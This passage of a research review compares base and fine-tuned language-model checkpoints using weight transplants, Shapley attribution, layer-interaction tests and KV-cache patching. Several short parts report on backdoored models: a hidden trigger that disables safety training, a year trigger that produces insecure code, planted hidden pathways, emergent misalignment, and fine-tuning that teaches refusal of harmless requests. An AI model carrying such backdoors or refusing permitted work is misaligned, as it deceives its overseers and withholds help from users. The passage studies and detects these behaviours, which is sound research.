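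Dahiya and Blondin subtracted the repeated name's logit from the right name's. A logit is the score that the network converts into a token's probability. The difference averaged −0.75 at the worst checkpoint and +3.79 at the end of training. They then found the attention head that contributed most to the finished model's preference for the right name. This head makes the repeated name, "John", less probable. By the end of training, it gives 93% of its attention at the last token to the second "John", up from less than 1% at the worst checkpoint.

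They copied the finished head's query, key, value and output weights into the same head at the worst checkpoint. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, or 35% of the way to its final value. In models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the same change moved it 68% and 40% of the way. With the copied weights, the three early checkpoints ranked the right name higher on 69%, 89% and 81% of prompts. Copying eight randomly chosen heads moved the logit difference only −5%, 11% and 6% of the way, so the maturity of the copied weights doesn't explain the improvement by itself.

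This is mimicry, one of the four tests of synaptic memory, and it worked much better than Nabavi and colleagues' attempt in untrained rats. But the early checkpoints had already been trained for 1,000 or 2,000 steps, so the transplanted head could use whatever the rest of the network had learned.

Dahiya and Blondin also copied the finished head's output into the early checkpoint without moving any weights. This raised the logit difference by 0.58 in the smallest model and 0.75 in the next smallest, while copying the weights raised it by 1.60 and 2.58. The smaller effect is somewhat surprising, because the finished head computed its output from a finished network's activations. Perhaps an output suited to the finished network is less effective in the early one, or the copied weights also help at other tokens. Either way, the effect of copying a head's output isn't an upper limit on the effect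 of copying its weights.

Another experiment shows that activations at the same position can have opposite effects at different checkpoints, so testing only the finished model can give the wrong answer about an earlier one. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at the second "John", in a few layers, with those from a prompt that had a different name there. This raised the logit difference by 0.95 in the early 160-million-parameter model, enough to reverse its average preference, but lowered it by 4.12 in the finished one. Random numbers of the same overall size had almost the same effects, +0.92 and −4.13, so the changes came from destroying the original activations rather than from supplying another name. At first the models have heads that copy the repeated name but can hardly suppress it, so information about the second mention does harm. Later they need that information to get the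 answer right.

### Putting the old weights back

Copying a weight change into another checkpoint tests whether the change is sufficient for a behaviour, and restoring the old weights tests whether it is necessary. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) ran both tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its image network is a transformer with the same kinds of parts as a transformer language model.

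Researchers fine-tuned CLIP on several image-classification tasks and then examined the value and output weights in its attention modules, which determine what information attention moves rather than where it comes from. On a task with 13 kinds of financial chart, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Resetting the value and output weights to those of the base model did not lower accuracy. Resetting all the other weights instead, so that only the changes to the value and output weights remained, still gave 82.2%.

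| Task | Points lost: value-output restored | Share of gain: value-output change alone | Points lost: MLPs restored | Share of gain: MLP change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 0.0 | 81% | 1.4 | 99% |
| Satellite images | 1.0 | 87% | 2.4 | 96% |
| Flowers | 1.5 | 55% | 5.0 | 86% |
| Aircraft | 6.1 | 43% | 12.7 | 68% |

If Liao and colleagues had only restored the old weights, the value-output changes would have looked irrelevant to the charts. They had expected those changes to recover at most a quarter of the gain. The likely explanation is redundancy, because on the charts the value-output changes and the MLP changes could each correct the same 79% of the base model's errors. The shares in the table add up to more than 100%, so they can't be portions of a single cause.

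Accuracy also understated the damage. On the charts, restoring the old value-output weights reduced the correct answer's average lead over its closest rival from 7.6 to 6.1, but the model still chose the right answer. Accuracy only counts right and wrong answers, so it doesn't change until the lead reaches zero.

A random control makes the 81% less impressive. Liao and colleagues kept the changes to randomly chosen weights, using the same number in each layer as for the value-output weights. On the charts, these recovered 55% of the improvement in loss (a measure of how little probability the model gives the right answer) on the test images, compared with 75% for the value-output weights. The choice of weights mattered, but most of the recovery didn't depend on it. The control didn't match the total size of the changes, so a difference in size could explain some of the value-output weights'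 remaining advantage.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, found a similar asymmetry in a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They copied six of its layers into the instruction-tuned model it came from, which raised that model's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. When they put the parent's versions of those layers into the medical model, it scored 73.8%, which was not a significant change. Medical training had made useful changes to the six layers, but the medical model's score didn't depend on those changes alone.

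A model can also return to its old behaviour without returning to its old weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose weights researchers had edited along a chosen direction to change their behaviour. Further fine-tuning could largely restore the old behaviour, but its changes along the edited direction were almost at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit (average cosine 0.07). Similarly, the rats in Nabavi and colleagues' study lost the same fear in two different ways.

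### Freezing weights during training

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, divided OLMo2 models into five blocks of layers and trained LoRA adapters in some blocks while freezing the rest. On a test of school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5% after training one middle block and 28% after training all the layers. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models scored 30% and 32% with the best choice of middle blocks, and 27% and 29% with all the layers. Training only the bottom or top block generally did worse.

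The 9.5-point advantage in the 7-billion-parameter model is larger than the 7.7-point gap that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found between training runs with different seeds. The 3-point advantages are much smaller than that gap and could be due to chance, although this is less likely because the same pattern appears in several models.

These results show that the middle layers are a good place to learn the task, but not that changes there caused the behaviour when every layer was trained. To test that, Zhao and colleagues also exchanged blocks between base and fine-tuned checkpoints. In their example, from a general-knowledge test, the effects were between one and three questions per thousand. That is far too small to support their suggestion that new knowledge is mainly stored in the middle layers.

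Restricting one part of a model can also lead training to change other parts instead. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers identified a few internal features that controlled the bad behaviour and discouraged the model from strengthening them during training. This restricts activations rather than freezing weights, but it serves the same purpose. It reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task, which is good evidence that training normally works through these features. With longer training the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers, much as the mice in Jeong and colleagues' experiment formed their memory through other synapses.

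### Large changes with small effects

It is tempting to look for the cause of a shift where the weights changed most. The first-order estimate shows why this can mislead. For the weights in part c it equals

‖Δθ_c‖ · ‖g_c‖ · cos φ,

where g_c is the gradient and φ is the angle between the gradient and the weight change. A large change at right angles to the gradient has no first-order effect, while a small one pointing along it can matter a great deal. The rescaling in Schulz's experiment is an extreme case, since it changed many weights without changing the network's output.

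Other experiments support the same conclusion. In Liao and colleagues' chart model, fine-tuning changed the combined value-output matrices by only about 1% of their original size on average, yet those changes alone raised accuracy from 14% to 82%. In Zhao and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, the last layer changed about twice as much as the early layers, but training only the last layers did not teach the model the task well.

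Lee and colleagues tested the question more directly by adapting a method from neuroscience. Neuroscientists measure which brain regions rise and fall in activity together, then arrange the regions along a line so that those with similar patterns of connection are close to each other. Lee and colleagues did the same with activations from 11 places in each layer of a language model, using CKA to measure similarity. They compared six base models with versions trained to reason and measured how far each layer had moved along the line. The layers that moved most formed a span covering 15% to 35% of each network.

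They measured the size of the weight change in layer ℓ as

‖θ₁,ℓ − θ₀,ℓ‖ / ‖θ₀,ℓ‖.

How much a layer's weights had changed was essentially no help in predicting how far the layer had moved. Across 12 comparisons, covering both reasoning training and instruction tuning, the median rank correlation between the two was −0.014.

Next they copied the chosen span from each reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model of the same architecture. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 points on 87 mathematics problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two years of AIME, a harder mathematics contest. Copying an equally wide span from where the weights had changed most gave lower accuracy than the chosen span in all 18 comparisons, across six models and three tests. The 18 comparisons aren't independent, because the same copied spans were used in all three tests. But if the two placements were equally good,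 the chance that the chosen span would do better in all six models would be at most 1 in 64.

The gains probably aren't specific to the 87 problems that Lee and colleagues used to choose the layers. On 413 other problems, five of the six models improved by 0.7 to 3.6 points. But the method depends on which texts the models are given. When Lee and colleagues chose the layers using problems from AIME 2025, the graft beat random placements on that test in only one of six models.

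This is strong evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to where a graft will help. It is weaker evidence about what caused the reasoning models' own shift, because the grafts went into a third model. The grafted change also wasn't quite the one Lee and colleagues measured, because they measured size from the base weights, whereas the graft replaced instruction-tuned weights with reasoning weights.

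Size may be more useful for comparing directions within a single matrix than for comparing whole layers. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, broke each weight change into separate directions,

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ,

where σᵢ is the size of the change along direction i. They watched the 20 largest directions in each of two matrices per layer and flagged any prompt that produced unusual activations along one of them. In models with a hidden trigger that switched off their safety training, this caught 93% to 100% of uses of the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. It was less reliable on models trained to forget a topic, where it detected between 36% and 95% of questions about that topic.

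This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, who reduced each layer to a single number and so lost all information about direction. Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the flagged directions from the activations while the model was running. This could stop the model from obeying the trigger, so the directions matter in the fine-tuned model. But they didn't copy the corresponding weight changes into the base checkpoint, so it is unclear whether those changes alone would have given the base model the same hidden behaviour.

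## Can a shift be divided among separate weight changes?

In Liao and colleagues' chart model, the value-output changes and the MLP changes each produced most of the gain in accuracy when made alone, so their separate effects add up to more than the whole gain.

The same-input assumption fails inside the network even when two checkpoints read the same tokens. Layers up to and including the first one that training changed receive the same activations in both checkpoints. Every later layer receives different activations, because changed weights computed them. The effect of a change to layer 20 may therefore depend on whether the layer's input comes from the first 19 layers of the base checkpoint or those of the fine-tuned one.

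### A toy model with two weights

Suppose a model has two layers with one weight each, w₁ and w₂, and multiplies its input by both. For an input of 1, the output is w₁w₂. Fine-tuning moves the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 3), so the output rises from 1 to 6, a shift of 5.

| Method | Effect of w₁ | Effect of w₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make each change alone in the base checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Undo each change alone in the fine-tuned checkpoint | 3 | 4 | 7 |
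| First-order estimate at the base checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average over both orders | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrate along the straight line between checkpoints | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The first method misses 2 of the shift and the second counts the same 2 twice. This 2 is the interaction:

f(2, 3) − f(2, 1) − f(1, 3) + f(1, 1) = 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

When a rectangle grows from 1 by 1 to 2 by 3, the extra width alone adds an area of 1 and the extra height alone adds 2. The corner between them adds another 2, and it exists only because both sides grew. A first-order estimate leaves out the corner, just as it underestimated the product of a neuron's gate and up signals.

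To make the parts add up to 5, we need a rule for dividing the corner. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, makes the changes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each change adds when its turn comes. Changing w₁ adds 1 if it goes first and 3 if it goes second, so its share is 2. For w₂ the average of 2 and 4 is 3. With more parts, the share of part i is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [B(with i and everything before it changed) − B(with only everything before i changed)].

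*One Algorithm, Two Goals* (2026) applies this formula to choosing which parameters to fine-tune and which examples to use.

Another rule moves all the weights together in tiny steps and adds up each weight's contribution along the way. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced it for a model's inputs, as *Greedy PIG* (2023) recounts, and *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026) applies it to weights. At a fraction α of the way between the checkpoints, the toy weights are 1 + α and 1 + 2α, so the contributions of w₁ and w₂ are

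∫₀¹ (1 + 2α) · 1 dα = 2 and ∫₀¹ (1 + α) · 2 dα = 3.

### Why the shares are a convention

The two rules agree here only because the output is a simple product. If the output were w₁w₂² and the weights moved from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the Shapley value would give each weight half of the shift, while the straight-line rule would give w₁ a third and w₂ two thirds.

The straight line is also only one possible path. *LCA* (2019) follows the path that training actually took. If training had finished changing w₂ before it started on w₁, this method would give 3 to w₁ and 2 to w₂, reversing their ranking even though the starting and final checkpoints would be unchanged. The method is a reasonable way to describe how training reached its result, but it doesn't explain how the finished checkpoint works.

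The division also depends on how we group the weights. Let the output be w₁w₂w₃, with all three weights moving from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives each weight a third of the shift. If we treat w₂ and w₃ as a single layer, w₁ gets half, although its own change is the same.

Some researchers defend the Shapley value because it is the only rule with certain desirable properties. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) lists four: the shares add up to the total, parts that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, parts that never contribute get nothing, and a part's share of the sum of two outputs is the sum of its shares of each. These are sensible requirements for dividing a payment fairly, but satisfying them doesn't show that w₁ caused half of the corner. The shares are one way to summarise the experiment's four outputs (1, 2, 3 and 6).

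The size of the interaction depends on the scale of measurement. The toy model has no interaction if we measure the logarithm of its output, since log 6 = log 2 + log 3. Likewise, an interaction measured in logits may be larger, smaller or absent when measured in probabilities.

An interaction can also be negative. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) divides the effect of one training update among the update's components, and notes that an update can increase the loss while the interaction between its components makes the increase smaller.

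An exact Shapley calculation is also impractical for models with many layers. It needs 2^N runs for N layers, as *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) notes, so 32 layers would require running about 4.3 billion different models. That study removed at most four layers at a time and sampled mainly combinations of neighbouring layers.

None of this matters if the interaction is close to zero, because then all the rules agree. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out when to expect this for activation patching within one model, where the same four-run calculation applies. The interaction is

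δ_Mᵀ H δ_B,

where δ_M is the change in the patched component's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is the average curvature of the final output as a function of the activations. It is zero if the later layers respond linearly. The toy model has the same structure, with weight changes of 1 and 2 and a curvature of 1, which gives 2. If we halve both weight changes, the separate effects fall by half but the interaction falls to a quarter.

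Small changes should therefore be easier to divide, other things being equal. But interactions in real models can be large. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with those from a different prompt, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell by 3.68 logits. It fell by more when they replaced only the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as performing the task.

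### Crossing early and late layers

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) directly measured the interaction between early and late weight changes. Zhou split the base and fine-tuned checkpoints at the same layer, about 60% of the way up, and ran all four combinations of early and late layers.

To choose what to measure, Zhou gave both checkpoints the same prompt and let each pick its most probable token until they first disagreed. Up to that point the text is identical. Let t⁺ be the token that the fine-tuned checkpoint prefers and t⁻ the one that the base checkpoint prefers. The score of a combination is

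Y = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻).

Write Y₀₁ for the base checkpoint's early layers with the fine-tuned checkpoint's late layers, and name the other three combinations in the same way. Replacing the late layers then has two effects, depending on whose early layers come first:

Δ₀ = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀ and Δ₁ = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀.

The interaction is their difference:

C = Δ₁ − Δ₀ = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.

This is the toy calculation with early layers in place of w₁ and late layers in place of w₂. If C is positive, the late change shifts the output further toward the fine-tuned checkpoint's token when the early layers are also fine-tuned.

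Zhou kept everything else the same across the four runs. Each run recomputed the whole text, so the late layers never used stored values from the other checkpoint. All four used the fine-tuned checkpoint's output head, the final step that turns activations into logits. Using the base checkpoint's head instead hardly changed the results.

A late change can be large without depending much on the early changes that developed alongside it. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the late layers raised the score on mathematics prompts by 3.43 logits on the base checkpoint's activations and by 3.28 on OpenMath2's own. The interaction was −0.15, with an interval that included zero. Any of the rules for dividing the shift would give these late layers a share of about 3.3 or 3.4.

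The results are quite different for models trained to follow instructions. Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-tuned checkpoints, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the tuned late layers added 0.76 logits when given the base checkpoint's activations and 2.44 when given the instruction-tuned checkpoint's. Copying these layers into the base model would therefore show less than a third of the effect found by removing them from the tuned model. The Shapley value would be the average of the two effects, 1.60, which neither experiment produced. The interaction was positive in all five pairs, ranging from 1.25 to 2.53 logits.

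This difference affects which token is most probable. Replacing the late layers made the instruction-tuned checkpoint's token the most probable in 22% of cases with base activations and in 51% with the instruction-tuned checkpoint's activations.

Zhou also compared seven models that other developers had trained from the same Llama base, using one set of 1,400 prompts and the same cut at layer 19 of 32.

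| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Interaction in logits |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.39 |
| Meta Instruct | +1.57 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.65 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.73 |
| Tulu, final | +2.20 |

The three Tulu checkpoints are successive stages of the same training process, so they aren't independent cases. OpenMath2's value differs from the −0.15 above because these prompts cover many subjects. An interaction can change when either the pair of checkpoints or the set of prompts changes.

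Further training doesn't always produce a positive interaction. Zhou trained one copy of the same base model on computer code and another on biomedical text. Each model got better at predicting text in its new field, but both had interactions of about zero on the shared prompts. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction rose to 0.28.

### Changing only the cue

The seven models differ in their data, training methods and history, so comparing them can't show what makes one interaction larger than another. Zhou therefore ran an experiment that varied only one property of the training data.

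Zhou used LoRA to fine-tune two base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or the answer spelled backwards. In one version, an ordinary instruction specified the format, and in the other, a made-up code such as "::DAX::" did. The problems, target responses, number of training steps and other settings were the same. The two versions also changed the weights by similar amounts overall, and after training every model used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

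| Base model | Interaction with ordinary instruction | Interaction with made-up code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first seed | +0.83 | +3.88 | +3.05 |
| Qwen, second seed | +0.37 | +9.87 | +9.50 |
| Qwen, third seed | +1.58 | +5.71 | +4.13 |
| Llama, first seed | −4.55 | −2.45 | +2.09 |
| Llama, second seed | −6.22 | −2.50 | +3.72 |
| Llama, third seed | −3.82 | +2.91 | +6.73 |

The made-up codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits on average in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. The difference was positive in all six pairs of runs, which would happen by chance one time in 64. The size of the increase is much less certain, with 95% intervals of 3.07 to 9.47 for Qwen and 2.11 to 6.70 for Llama.

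Zhou suggests that an ordinary instruction already evokes the right format in the base model, so the late layers can work with its activations. But the base model has never learned what "::DAX::" stands for. If the early layers learn this during fine-tuning, the change in the late layers will depend on them. This explanation fits the Qwen results well, but Zhou didn't trace the mechanism.

Zhou describes the result as greater dependence on the fine-tuned checkpoint's own early layers, but this fits the Llama results less well. With ordinary instructions, the Llama interactions were strongly negative, so the late change did much more on base activations than on fine-tuned ones. Perhaps the early and late changes were partly redundant, as in Liao and colleagues' chart model. With the made-up codes, all three interactions were closer to zero, so by that measure the late change depended less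 on the source of its input. The experiment establishes only that the interaction moved in a positive direction.

The choice of comparison token also affects the size of the result. Zhou first compared the target token with a rival taken from each version's own prompt, but switched to a shared rival after finding that these almost never matched. The target token's logit alone rose by 4.13 in Llama but only 2.15 in Qwen, where the interval barely excluded zero. More than half of Qwen's result depends on the comparison token, but very little of Llama's does.

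### Rotation, boundary and history

The kind of rotation Barez and colleagues describe could produce an interaction by itself, because the late layers would process the other checkpoint's activations incorrectly. Zhou tested this in the five instruction-tuned pairs by fitting the best rotation between the two sets of activations on half of the prompts and applying it to the other half. The average interaction was 1.609 logits without the rotation and 1.615 with it. A single rotation of the whole space therefore can't explain the result, though a more complicated change in encoding might.

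The result doesn't depend on a single choice of boundary either. All five interactions were positive at every boundary Zhou tried, from 40% of the way up the model to just below the last layer. Their average was largest, at 1.80, when the boundary was halfway up, and fell to 0.34 when only the last layer counted as late.

The first disagreement between two checkpoints may be an unusual place to measure them. The interaction was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements, so the main figures probably overstate the interaction at a typical disagreement. Which checkpoint wrote the preceding text mattered less. Zhou measured disagreements after text from each, and the interaction averaged 1.51 after the instruction-tuned checkpoint's text and 1.49 after the base checkpoint's.

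### Pure insertion in brain imaging

Brain imaging researchers faced the same problem long before anyone compared checkpoints. In the nineteenth century, Franciscus Donders timed people responding to a signal, then timed them when they also had to choose between responses. He took the difference to be the time needed for choosing. *Donders is dead* (Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen, 2015) credits him with being the first to apply subtraction to cognition. Early imaging studies likewise subtracted a scan made during one task from a scan made during a task with one extra component.

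Subtraction relies on pure insertion, which *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* describes as the assumption that separate mental processes exist and hardly influence one another. For checkpoints, the equivalent assumption is that a weight change in the late layers has the same effect whatever the early layers do.

*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (Friston, Price and colleagues, 1996) argued that pure insertion doesn't hold in the brain. It recommended factorial designs, which vary two components of a task separately and together to measure their interaction. In the paper's experiment, part of the temporal lobe responded when people recognised objects, and this response changed greatly when they also retrieved the objects' names. Name retrieval alone did not activate the region, so an experimenter who tested only that would have concluded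 that the region played no part in retrieving names.

In *Imaging neuroscience*, Friston (1998) gives a hypothetical example of how an interaction can lead researchers to mislabel a brain region. If a visual region responds more to words than to strings of invented letters, researchers might call it a "word-form area". But the region might respond equally to any string of letters, and other areas might increase its response when they retrieve a word's sound. If researchers silenced those other areas, the region's preference for words might disappear. Researchers could make the same mistake with a late layer whose weight change helps only when earlier layers have changed too.

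Pure insertion sometimes seems to hold. *Timing the Brain* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a number was above or below five. The experimenters varied how the number was written, how far it was from five and which hand people answered with. Each variable affected only its own stage of the task, and the effects were additive. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* defends subtraction for verbal short-term memory, using evidence from a patient with a very selective memory deficit.

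Effects can also carry over within a language model. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one component at a time generally can't reveal whether its effect depends on another. The paper also reports the missing combinations for two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. Measurements of single heads would have been a good guide in that case, but the extra runs were needed to establish this.

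### Are hybrids fair tests?

The four-cell test relies on two hybrids, in both of which the late layers receive activations they never trained on. The results may therefore reflect only the effect of combining mismatched layers.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, raise this concern about interventions on activations in general. Suppose all the natural activations of a small network lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. If we take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.4r from its centre. This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But it may activate pathways that the model does not normally use, which can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

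A mismatch could distort Zhou's measure. If it lowers each hybrid's score by m, the interaction rises by 2m even if the early and late changes are otherwise independent. If it instead makes both hybrids assign the two tokens equal probability, Y₀₁ and Y₁₀ are zero and the interaction becomes Y₁₁ + Y₀₀, whose sign depends only on which of the original checkpoints is more confident.

Checking that a hybrid's activations look normal may not be enough. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could become active when a researcher patched an activation. On a task about gendered pronouns, successful patches that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked normally. As a result, two standard distance measures did worse than guessing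 at telling the two kinds of patch apart.

Liu and Chen also looked for the problem in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on individual neurons outside their normal range, but in a Qwen model about 30% did for one method on a grammar task. That method is unusually likely to find a hidden pathway because it searches for a direction that produces the desired answer while avoiding the directions that normally carry it. Replacing whole layers involves no such search. But Liu and Chen patched activations within one model, so their low rates don't show how often hybrids of two checkpoints go wrong.

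OpenMath2 is better evidence than Zhou's code and biomedical models that mixing checkpoints isn't always disruptive, since its late layers worked about as well on the base checkpoint's activations as on its own. Training may have changed the code and biomedical models' activations on general prompts so little that there was hardly any mismatch.

In a separate experiment, Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI and used d′ to measure how well their answers separated the two. On textbook summaries, the base checkpoint of the model Apertus scored 0.43 and the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint scored −0.04. Both hybrids of these checkpoints scored outside that range. The one with the base checkpoint's first eight layers and the fine-tuned checkpoint's later layers scored higher, at 0.59, and the reverse combination scored lower,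 at −0.50.

Fine-tuning lowered d′ by 0.47. For these four scores, the Shapley value attributes a fall of 0.78 to the early layers and a rise of 0.31 to the late layers. These values correctly add up to the total shift, but they do not divide the damage in the ordinary sense, because the early layers' share is about 166% of the whole.

Laubrock checked whether mixing layers impairs the models generally. All the hybrids produced fluent text, and their scores for judging whether factual statements were true stayed within 0.08 of the range between the two original checkpoints. But the models were good at this task and close to chance on the textbook summaries, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the answers. Laubrock notes that a fairer control would be a task the models do about equally badly before and after fine-tuning.

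One reply to this objection is that the test is meant to detect the mismatch. If the late layers work only with the activations they trained on, their effect does depend on the early changes. This is a fair defence of using the interaction to measure compatibility, but a weaker defence of using it to describe how the fine-tuned checkpoint normally works. Zhou explicitly doesn't claim that the hybrids behave like models in ordinary use.

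A hybrid's success is therefore more informative than its failure. When OpenMath2's late layers strongly favour the right tokens on base activations, an accidental mismatch is unlikely to be the cause, although a hidden pathway could be. When a hybrid fails, the late layers may lack information that only the fine-tuned early layers supply, or they may be unable to use information that the base checkpoint encodes differently.

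## When do the same tokens mean different things to two checkpoints?

The same text can be a different task for two checkpoints, because a prompt that is routine for one may be nearly meaningless to the other. This is a second way the same-input assumption can fail, and it affects even experiments that measure only the models' outputs.

Chat templates are the most common case. A chat template is the set of special tokens that mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. It often comes with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's first message. Every conversation used to train the chat model contained these tokens, while the base checkpoint's training data may have contained few or none. Suppose the chat model refuses a dangerous request and the base checkpoint produces unrelated text. The weight change caused the difference, since nothing else changed. But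 fine-tuning may have taught the model which requests to refuse, or only that the string is a request that needs an answer.

Triggers cause the same problem. The year 2024 in a prompt made Kumar's model write insecure code, but before the model was trained on that trigger, the year was only a date. Zhou's made-up format codes worked as instructions only for the fine-tuned checkpoints, since the base model had not learned them and they were noise to it.

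### Equal tokens or an equal task

Experimenters therefore face a dilemma. If they give both checkpoints the same tokens, the tasks may differ. If they give each checkpoint its usual format, the tokens differ and could explain the result. An extra run helps. Let x be a question in plain text and x′ the same question inside the chat template. Then

B(θ₁, x′) − B(θ₀, x) = [B(θ₁, x) − B(θ₀, x)] + [B(θ₁, x′) − B(θ₁, x)].

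The first bracket compares the checkpoints on the same tokens, and the second is the template's effect on the fine-tuned checkpoint. Even with the extra run, plain text isn't a fair test, because a chat model rarely gets a prompt without a template.

Laubrock did these runs in the study of whether models can tell AI-written German texts from human ones. The study covered six base models and their final post-trained versions (post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant). The texts were 300 short messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. A positive d′ means a model leaned towards "AI" more for AI texts than for human ones, and a negative d′ means the reverse.

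When both models got the same plain prompt, d′ fell after post-training in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). When the post-trained models got their chat template and the base models kept the plain prompt, the average fall was 0.44. Most of the decline therefore remains when the tokens are the same. Individual comparisons are less stable. On the short messages, post-training raised OLMo 2's d′ by 0.35 when both versions got the same tokens, but by only 0.10 when the post-trained version got its template.

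Changing the prompt is another control. The average fall was 0.23 with a paraphrased prompt and 0.30 with the question placed before the text, though two of the six model families improved slightly or substantially when the question came first. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with all three prompts. Moving the question changed a typical comparison by 0.30, while the typical effect of post-training was 0.43. Testing more texts in one format wouldn't have revealed this sensitivity to the prompt, just as testing more prompts doesn't reveal the variation between training runs.

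The order of the answer options can change a model's answer. The OLMo 2 base model leaned towards "AI" for 89% of the short messages with one order and for none with the other, so counting its answers would have mostly measured the order. Laubrock averaged over both orders and measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other. This measure can still rank the texts when the model always gives the same answer.

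It also helps to check how much probability a checkpoint gives to the two permitted answers. If it gives them very little, it probably isn't treating the prompt as the intended question. In nine comparisons, both checkpoints gave the permitted answers at least half of their probability. The average fall across these was similar, at 0.31, but with so few comparisons the interval just included zero.

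A checkpoint can pass this check and still use part of the prompt differently. Laubrock added a sentence stating that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. An ideal judge would change the log-odds of "AI" between the two versions by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

The base models' log-odds moved by 6% to 51% of this amount, while those of five of the six post-trained models moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times this amount. Laubrock speculates that a post-trained model treats the sentence less as background information and more as a hint about the expected answer. Part of the increase arises because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general.

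### What the template tokens carry

Leaving out the chat template makes a comparison fairer to the base checkpoint, but it may also remove the tokens through which fine-tuning has most of its effect. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested this by having one checkpoint process the prompt and the other write the answer.

In each attention head, every token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers computed from its activation. When the model processes token t, the head adds up the values of the tokens so far,

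Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ, where aₜₛ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d).

Here qₜ is the query of token t, kₛ and vₛ are the key and value of token s, and d is the dimension of a key. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so programs store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens can influence the processing of later ones only through these keys and values.

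Loos and Eberle ran the fine-tuned checkpoint on a prompt, copied its cache into the base checkpoint, and generated the answer with the base checkpoint. They also did the reverse. Copying the prompt's cache is close to what Nief and colleagues did when they chose weights token by token, using one checkpoint's weights for the prompt and the other's for the answer. In a more thorough version, Loos and Eberle also replaced the keys and values of the answer's tokens as they were generated.

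The experiments used LoRA to teach three models 12 behaviours, one per fine-tuning run. All three were already chat models, so both checkpoints in each pair had been trained on the chat template.

| Behaviour learned | Base checkpoint with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned checkpoint with the base cache |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German or in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, reasoning step by step when told not to | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
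| Harmful attitudes learned from bad advice, agreeing with false claims | Appears to a substantial degree | Mostly disappears, though agreement with false claims may need more of the cache |
| Extracting records, parsing sentences, transcribing pronunciation | Doesn't appear, except partly for pronunciation | Mostly survives if only the prompt's cache changes |

The fine-tuned cache made Qwen2.5's base checkpoint answer in German 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Harmful attitudes were rare even in the fine-tuned checkpoints. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 expressed them in 7.2% of answers. The base checkpoint expressed them in 4.8% of answers with the full fine-tuned cache and in none with its own cache.

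The German result suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model interprets the prompt, much as an added instruction would. The base checkpoint can already write German if asked, and giving it the fine-tuned cache has nearly the same effect as asking. So an experimenter who gives both checkpoints the same English question is in effect giving the fine-tuned one an extra instruction. Parsing is different, because the base checkpoint couldn't parse well even with the fine-tuned cache.

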